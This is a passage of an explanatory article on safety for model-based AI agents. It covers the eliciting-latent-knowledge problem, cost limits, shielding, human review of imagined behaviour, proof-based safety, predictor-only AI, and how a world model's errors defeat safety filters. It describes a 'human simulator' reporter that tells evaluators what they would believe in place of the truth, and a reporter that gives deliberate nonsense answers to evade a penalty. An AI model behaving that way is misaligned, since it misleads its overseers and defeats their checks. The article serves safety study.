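| The diamond stays in place | A diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A clumsy thief takes it | An empty stand | "No" | "No" |
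| A thief takes it and fakes the camera view | A diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The two give different answers only in the last case, and people can't label that case correctly because they don't know the diamond is gone. If they include such a case and label it wrongly, training will favour the human simulator, which reproduces their mistake.

One proposed fix is to penalise complicated reporters. The human simulator has to model how people reason about everything in the video, whereas the direct translator may only have to look up where the diamond is. But the translator may have to grow with the world model, while the human simulator's size depends on human reasoning and stays the same. If the world model represented the vault as a vast number of atoms, finding the diamond among them could be more complicated than imitating a person, and the penalty would then favour the human simulator.

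Another fix is to penalise reporters that work with many world models, because a translator fits one particular model, while a human simulator works with any model that predicts videos. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* repeats the counterexample that a human simulator could avoid this penalty by first checking whether it is connected to the expected model and giving nonsense answers if it is not.

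Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, because they want a method that works no matter how capable AI becomes. Their counterexamples therefore show that these fixes aren't guaranteed to work, but not how often they would fail in practice.

### Progress on eliciting knowledge

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped that within a year they would be much closer to solving the problem, or at least understand what makes it so difficult. The clearest theoretical result since then helps explain the difficulty. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method based only on an agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the training feedback is correct.

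The theorem covers methods that don't distinguish between agents that perform equally well in training. If the evaluator would make a mistake in some situation outside training, such a method may produce an agent that predicts the evaluator's answer instead of giving its own. Suppose an engineer correctly labels thousands of simple programs as working or broken. An agent that learns to spot bugs and one that learns to predict the engineer's verdict will perform equally well until they meet a bug the engineer can't see. If the evaluator also makes mistakes during training, in a pattern the agent can learn, every agent that performs as well as possible will imitate the evaluator.

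The main theorem shows that training may go wrong, but it gives no probability that it will. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that look inside the agent, such as a penalty on complexity. Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the agent describe the world with the same variables. Without that assumption, it may not be clear what an honest answer would be.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under oversight of varying quality and telling it how good the oversight is. At deployment, people would ask it to answer as if an ideal evaluator were checking. This could work if the model extrapolates correctly from weaker evaluators to an ideal one, but feedback from weaker evaluators can't confirm that it has.

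Experiments with language models are more encouraging. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. In every setting, the most effective techniques supplied the opening words of a reply and let the model continue, which often revealed the secret. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes recovered correct answers from the internals of models whose written answers were wrong. It trains a second persona to report what the model knows. Researchers could check these results because they already knew the answers, whereas nobody outside the model would know the answer in the vault example.

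### Byrnes's four objections

Byrnes doesn't think tools for reading networks would be enough to make a brain-like agent safe. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he argues that the agent's world model would have millions of entries, that some may be hard to understand, and that they would keep changing as the agent learned. He also argues that a company that kept pausing its agent to study them would lose to a less careful competitor.

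He illustrates the first objection with a charismatic salesperson, who relies on thousands of habits that are hard to put into words. The work on Sokoban supports the second objection, because researchers couldn't label every channel even in that small network.

People who expect separate modules to be easier to inspect answer that nobody would need to understand everything inside each module. Designers could train another network to translate the world model's latent states into text, and reviewers could read the translation of a proposed plan. This would leave much less to inspect. But the translating network would be a reporter, and training it on text that people approve could produce a human simulator, which reports what a person would believe instead of what the world model predicts.

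Another answer is to make the world model learn slowly, or change it only between released versions, so that people and their tools can keep up. This is easier when the world model is separate from the policy, and Dreamer 4 already keeps its transformer frozen while the policy practises. But the restriction would remove much of the advantage of an agent whose main strength is learning as it works, which raises the objection about competition again.

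How much that objection matters depends on how much inspection weakens or delays an agent. MuZero lost little or no playing strength when researchers added a decoder, so companies would have little reason to avoid something similar. They would have much more reason to avoid inspections that stopped an agent for days after every change. Byrnes considers it a red herring whether these world models are easier to read than language models, because developers would have to deal with all four problems either way. He supports interpretability research as one part of a safety plan, but doesn't think it removes the need to worry about the agent's goals.

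## Which safeguards does the separation into parts make possible?

People can put a check between the planner's predictions and its actions even when they can't fully understand a plan. The agent can reject plans that it predicts would break a safety limit, or hand control to a more careful policy when danger looks likely. People can also judge dangerous behaviour simulated in the world model before any machine carries it out. More ambitious proposals would require a mathematical proof of safety, leave out the planner, or aim it at human values found in the world model. The simpler checks have greatly reduced accidents in simulation. But most of these safeguards rely on the world model's predictions, so a danger missing from the model can get past several of them at once.

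### Limits on imagined costs

A designer who wants a robot to avoid collisions could subtract points from its reward for each one, but the robot would then accept a collision whenever it expected enough reward in return. Constrained reinforcement learning instead counts violations such as collisions in a separate number, called the cost, and the agent has to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its total cost below a limit. LeCun's guardrail objectives are similar.

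*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) adds a cost to Dreamer 3 and trains the world model to predict each step's cost as well as its reward. One version plans before it acts. It samples hundreds of action sequences, runs each one 15 steps ahead in the model and discards those whose predicted cost is over the limit. From the rest it keeps the sequences with the highest predicted reward, then samples new ones around them, much as TD-MPC2 does. If too few sequences stay within the limit, it looks for the lowest predicted cost instead.

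Another version doesn't plan when it acts. It trains a policy in imagination to maximise

reward − λ(cost − limit)

where λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, works as a price on violations. It rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while the cost is under it. Suppose the limit is 2, and the agent can take a fast route with a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, or a slow route with a reward of 7 and a cost of 1. When λ is 0.5, the fast route scores 9 and the slow one 7.5, so the agent takes the fast route and breaks the limit. This pushes λ up. Once λ reaches 2, the scores are 6 and 9, and the agent takes the slow route. The planning version would have discarded the fast route from the start.

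Huang and colleagues tested both versions on Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach targets, push boxes or press buttons while avoiding hazards. On five tasks with camera images, the version with a trained policy earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier model-based method, and its score for safety violations was 94.3% lower. In a racing task, ordinary Dreamer 3 earned a reward of 32.2 with a violation score of 56.4. SafeDreamer's reward was about a fifth lower, at 25.3, and its violation score was 99% lower, at 0.43.

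A low cost alone doesn't show that a method works, because a robot that starts in a safe place can often avoid violations by standing still. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) compares SafeDreamer with the paper's own agent, SPOWL, and with TD-MPC2, which ignores costs. Each table entry gives the reward, then the cost, after 5 million steps.

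| Task | TD-MPC2 | SafeDreamer | SPOWL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, reach targets | 27.5 / 52.3 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 26.9 / 1.5 |
| The same, with more hazards | 27.4 / 179.0 | 5.2 / 0 | 13.7 / 4.8 |
| Simple robot, press buttons | 33.4 / 103.3 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 10.0 / 5.4 |
| Car, reach targets | 34.8 / 51.2 | 6.6 / 0 | 31.3 / 1.0 |
| Four-legged robot, reach targets | 27.9 / 72.6 | 1.1 / 0 | 19.0 / 0.3 |

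SafeDreamer was usually safe here but often barely did the task. It may have done worse than in its designers' tests partly because these robots used position and distance sensors instead of cameras. SPOWL has a cautious policy and a planner that looks three steps ahead. It takes the planner's action only if its value functions predict at least as much reward as the policy's action would bring, and no more cost. It also drops the fixed cost limit during planning and instead compares each plan with what the policy would do. Latyshev and colleagues found that a low fixed limit stopped the agent from exploring, while a higher one sharply increased violations.

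Errors in the cost model also make a limit of zero hard to use. Huang and colleagues set the limit at 2 in the camera tasks because their model predicted a small cost even in completely safe states, so no plan would have met a limit of zero. A planner that looks 15 steps ahead can also miss a hazard that is more than 15 steps away.

These agents learn about collisions by colliding with things during training. In the first task in the table, SPOWL's training cost averaged 0.0133 per step, or about 66,000 over 5 million steps. That is a quarter of TD-MPC2's training cost, but training this way would still destroy a real robot many times over.

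*SafeDojo* (2026) avoids most of this damage by training robot policies inside a video world model. The policies take camera images and a written instruction as input, and a separate network estimates the chance that each proposed movement will hit an obstacle. For each group of tasks, the system learned what collisions look like from 750 simulated runs with a collision and 750 without, so it needed no recordings of real ones.

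In simulated tests with obstacles near the target object, SafeDojo's policies completed the task without a collision in 53.25% of episodes, compared with 45% for the best competing method. When the obstacles were farther away but in the arm's path, an arrangement not used in training, its lead nearly disappeared (49.62% against 49.5%). On a real robot, 70% of attempts succeeded safely, though the number of trials was small.

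SafeDojo's policies also met their safety limit more easily in the world model than in practice. In one test, the average predicted cost was 0.101, about half the limit of 0.2. Yet with obstacles near the target, the policies completed the task in 64.5% of episodes, so at least 11% of all episodes included a collision. *SafeDojo* points out that staying under the limit in the world model doesn't establish that a robot will stay under it in use.

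### Shielding

A shield lets an agent follow its ordinary policy until the agent is about to do something dangerous, then overrides the policy. In the classic version, designers write a rule in formal logic, such as "don't have a collision, and stop at red lights", and supply a model of every part of the environment that affects whether the rule is broken. A program then works out which actions could lead to a violation and blocks them. The guarantee is strong, but designers can rarely supply such a model for a city street.

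*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) replaces the hand-written model with a learned one based on Dreamer 3. Before each action, the shield runs the policy forward in the world model many times and counts how many rollouts obey the rule for the next n steps. If enough do, the policy acts. Otherwise, a backup policy trained only to avoid violations takes over.

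On a small set of Atari games, this shield greatly reduced violations during training compared with other safety methods. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) applied it to the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium and again cut violations sharply. At first, the policy kept steering along the best route, which crossed a hazard, and the shield kept braking, so the robot never took the safe way round. Penalising the policy for expected violations made training more stable.

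A learned model can support only a probabilistic guarantee. Goodall and Belardinelli proved that the shield's estimate of the chance of staying safe is within ε of the true chance, with probability 1 − δ, if the number of rollouts m is at least

m = (2 / ε²) ln(2 / δ)

The shield needs 1,060 rollouts to produce an estimate within 0.1 of the truth at 99% confidence. A computer can run that many, but the proof also requires the world model's error on each step to be at most ε/n in every state, where ε is the error allowed in the estimate (here 0.1) and n is the number of steps the shield looks ahead. For ten steps, the predicted probability of any set of next states may differ from the true one by at most 0.01. Goodall and Belardinelli call this assumption "quite strong" and suggest that the model may need such accuracy only in states that matter for safety, but those are often the states an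 agent has visited least.

They also calculated how much experience would guarantee this accuracy for a model stored as a table. With 20 states and five actions, their formula requires about 40 million tries of each action the policy is likely to take in a state. This is a worst-case figure, and far fewer tries might be enough in practice. But an agent would still have to try the dangerous actions to learn how dangerous they are.

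The computer scientist Joseph Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, puts the acceptable failure rate for safety-critical systems at around one in 100 million per hour, and argues that AI components alone can't currently guarantee it. A shield would need about 460 million rollouts without a failure to show with 99% confidence that this rate is met, even if each rollout covered a full hour. The rollouts would all come from the same world model, so running more of them wouldn't correct the model's mistakes.

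A shield also needs to look far enough ahead. Goodall and Belardinelli give the example of a robot near two vats of acid. If the robot looks two squares ahead, it can avoid the vat beside it, but it may step onto a conveyor belt that will inevitably carry it to the other. A short horizon reduces an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward, but it makes a shield less useful. Goodall and Belardinelli extend the shield's horizon with a value function that estimates later costs, which adds another learned part that could be wrong. The backup policy has to work too, because a veto doesn't help if the replacement action also causes an accident.

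### Human judgement of imagined behaviour

Costs and shields require someone to define a violation in advance. People often recognise dangerous behaviour more easily than they can define it, but an agent that learns from their feedback normally has to do something dangerous before anyone can object. With a world model, the agent can simulate behaviour first, so people can object before it acts.

In 2019, Siddharth Reddy and colleagues introduced ReQueST, a method that first learns a world model from recorded behaviour. It then generates imagined behaviour, has a person rate it, and trains a reward model on the ratings. The agent uses the reward model to plan in the real environment only after this training.

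ReQueST looks for examples of imagined behaviour that the reward model rates very highly, because these may reveal a loophole. If a racing agent's reward model gives a high score to spinning on the grass, a person can correct the score before the agent tries it. In effect, the method uses model exploitation to improve the reward model. It also looks for examples that have very low predicted rewards, that several reward models disagree on, or that are unlike any the person has seen. In tests with simulated users on a navigation task and a car-racing game, ReQueST learned to recognise unsafe states without the agent visiting them during this training.

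Matthew Rahtz and colleagues tested ReQueST with real people in 2022. The agent had to collect objects in a three-dimensional world, which it saw in first person. Contractors supplied all the data, including safe demonstrations for the world model and ratings of imagined behaviour. The trained agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by standard reinforcement learning. This shows that people can give useful feedback on a learned model's video, at least in a simple world where danger is easy to see.

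But a world model trained only on safe demonstrations has to show convincingly what happens when an agent does something unsafe, with few or no examples to learn from. If the model doesn't know that a fall does damage, it might show raters an agent that steps off a ledge and carries on unharmed. Raters also face the problem of the diamond in the vault, because they see only what the model predicts the camera will show.

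### Proof against a model

Tests and ratings cover a limited number of cases, whereas a proof can cover every case that a model allows. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed building AI safety on such proofs, an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that model. The proof may show that harm is impossible or only that its probability is below some bound.

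Suppose a self-driving car follows another car, both at 20 metres per second, and the specification is that they must never collide. The world model assumes that the driving program reacts within 0.1 seconds and that both cars can brake at 6 to 8 metres per second squared. In the worst case, the car in front brakes at 8 and stops in 25 metres. The self-driving car travels 2 metres before it reacts and another 33.3 while braking at 6. A gap of 10.4 metres is therefore always enough. The proof covers every combination of braking rates in the range, which no set of road tests could do.

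On an icy patch, the car behind might brake at only 2 metres per second squared. It would then need 102 metres to stop, and a safe gap would be 77 metres. The proof is still mathematically correct, but it doesn't apply to an icy road.

Critics consider this the main weakness of the approach. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that nobody has, or is likely to get, a model of biology, society or the physical world accurate enough to support strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats. Even a perfect set of physical laws wouldn't be enough, because a proof about a particular place also needs accurate data about its present state. Supporters answer that a model needn't be exact if it allows for everything that could happen. In the example, designers could include braking rates as low as 2. But the car would then have to keep a 77-metre gap on every road, and the designers would need to have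 thought of ice beforehand.

The specification is difficult for a similar reason. "Do no serious harm to society" is harder to write down than "never collide". The verifier is now the least doubtful of the three parts, because AI systems have become good at writing proofs that a computer can check.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop the approach. The programme planned to use AI to help experts build models and specifications for particular fields, such as running an electricity grid. An AI controller could then act only within limits covered by a proof. This is more realistic than modelling the whole world, because engineers already have good models of power grids and can return control to conventional software under conditions the proof doesn't cover. The approach offers much less protection against an AI that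 can send emails, write software or design molecules, because nobody can list everything those actions might affect.

### A predictor without a planner

Another option is to build only the world model. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed this in 2025 under the name Scientist AI. One part of the system would produce theories that explain its data, with a probability for each, and another would use the theories to answer questions. The system would have no goals in the world and no planner. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in the same year to develop the idea.

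Scientist AI could help with research, and it could also act as a guardrail for other AI systems by estimating the probability that a proposed action will cause harm. Keeping several theories is important for this. Suppose it assigns a 90% probability to a theory in which an action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, and 10% to a theory in which the chance is 20%. If it used only the more likely theory, it would estimate the risk at 0.1%. Averaging over both gives about 2.1%, so a guardrail that blocked anything above 1% would stop the action. The average is useful only if the system includes the higher-risk theory and assigns it a reasonable probability.

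The main objection is that a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. Someone could build a planner by writing a short program that repeatedly queries the predictor for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carries out that action and reports the result back. AIXI shows that little else is needed in principle, because it chooses actions just by searching over a predictor's forecasts. Anyone who obtained a very capable Scientist AI would therefore already have most of what they needed to build a very capable agent.

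This objection is more about what people might do with the system than about accidents within it. A company that wanted only advice could keep the predictor without adding a planner, and people would still choose the actions. Sifakis makes a related point that world models in general can predict what might happen but can't determine which goals matter more or which actions are acceptable, so something else has to make those choices. Companies are under commercial pressure to let software make them, because people are slow and expensive.

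### Aiming the planner at values in the world model

If an agent's world model is good enough, it will contain information about people, including what they want. The planner could then use that information as its goal, so nobody would have to write human values as code. *Finding Goals in the World Model*, written during a 2022 training programme for alignment researchers, describes how this might work in a much more capable version of EfficientZero, the descendant of MuZero.

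The world model would first learn purely by predicting observations. A second program would find a particular person in the model, the operator, and estimate how that person would act in many situations. A third would work out which utility function best explains those actions. Designers would connect the planner only after these steps, and it would search for actions whose predicted results score highly on that utility function.

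To choose between utility functions, the proposal favours simple ones that the operator is good at achieving. Each function gets a weight of

2^(−length in bits) / (the chance that a random policy would do better than the operator)

Suppose someone walks to a shop by a slightly roundabout route. "Wants milk" takes 20 bits to describe, and one random policy in 1,000 would get the milk more effectively. "Wants milk, and wants to take exactly these turns" takes 40 bits, and only one policy in a million would do better. The second function fits the behaviour more closely, but the first gets about 1,000 times more weight. The method therefore treats the detour as a mistake, not as something the person values. It could also treat a real value as an error if the value takes many bits to describe.

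The proposal tests its calculation only on a tiny example with a few possible policies and goals. Nobody yet knows how to find a person in a neural network's world model, or how to swap that person's behaviour for a random policy to compare the two. A search for a person might instead find a thermometer, a chess program or evolution, which can look more effective than a person and have simpler goals. One reader asked why researchers who could find a person in the model would need such elaborate mathematics to identify that person's preferences.

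One of the designers had thought inner misalignment was a minor issue for model-based agents, but came to see it as the main problem with this plan. The world model has to represent people and other agents to predict them, so it might develop goals of its own. Another designer later decided that systems like EfficientZero were unlikely to lead to general intelligence. He expected the most powerful search to develop inside a network trained as a whole, where designers couldn't simply plug in a new goal.

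Continued learning is a further difficulty because the utility function scores sequences of latent states, and retraining the model can change what those states mean, as in Everitt and colleagues' example of the open door. Designers would have to find the operator and infer the goal again after every large change to the model.

### When the world model misses the danger

Suppose the road ahead of a car is icy, and the car's world model was learned without any data from icy roads. The first column of results below shows what each safeguard would do. The second shows what each would do if the model predicted the skid correctly but the designers had considered only collisions, not the possibility of frightening pedestrians.

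| Safeguard | The model doesn't know about ice | The designers forgot about frightening people |
|---|---|---|
| Cost limit | Predicts no collision and accepts the plan | Accepts a skid that just misses someone |
| Shield | Finds no violation in its rollouts and doesn't intervene | Finds no violation and doesn't intervene |
| Human feedback | People see the car stop in time and approve | People see the near miss and can object |
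| Proof | Proves that the car is safe on a dry road | Proves only that it won't hit anyone |
| Predictor as guardrail | Reports a low risk, unless another of its theories includes ice | Could warn of the near miss if someone asks about more than collisions |
| Planner aimed at human values | Has the right goal but chooses a plan that fails | Avoids the near miss if it has found the right values |

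Combining these safeguards would help with a forgotten rule, because people and a predictor can recognise harms that nobody listed. It would help much less if the model left out ice, because every check that used the same model would share the error. A value-equivalent model adds to the risk because it may leave out a fact that affects safety but not reward.

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) show how this happens. They trained a Dreamer 3 world model on 1,500 drives by a simulated car, then added a slippery zone that made the car move 1.5 times as fast as the model predicted. Each safety filter they tested was supposed to hand control to a safe policy before the car hit an obstacle.

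One filter used an ensemble of models and treated disagreement between them as a warning. The models agreed as closely inside the slippery zone as outside it, so the filter gave no warning and the car crashed. An uncertainty penalty based on the same disagreement would not have detected the zone either. Another filter checked whether the value function's estimates were consistent with each other. They were, because the value function had learned from the same faulty model, and this car crashed too.

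Cao and Bansal's own filter compares the model's last prediction with what the car then observes. When the car entered the slippery zone, the gap grew sharply, so the filter considered a wider range of states around its next prediction, assumed the worst of them, and steered away in time. In another test, a real robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, and the researchers gave the world model images two-thirds of a second old. Their filter prevented twice as many failed throws as the best competing filter.

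More caution also prevented robots from finishing their tasks. When the researchers disturbed the world model of a simulated arm, the arm had the fewest accidents with the ensemble filter, but mostly because the filter kept stopping it. With Cao and Bansal's filter, the arm had somewhat more accidents but completed more tasks.

Their method doesn't formally guarantee safety, and it can respond only after a prediction has gone wrong. A car that starts to slide may have time to slow down before it reaches an obstacle. But if the first wrong prediction is that a chemical plant won't explode, the correction will come only after the explosion.
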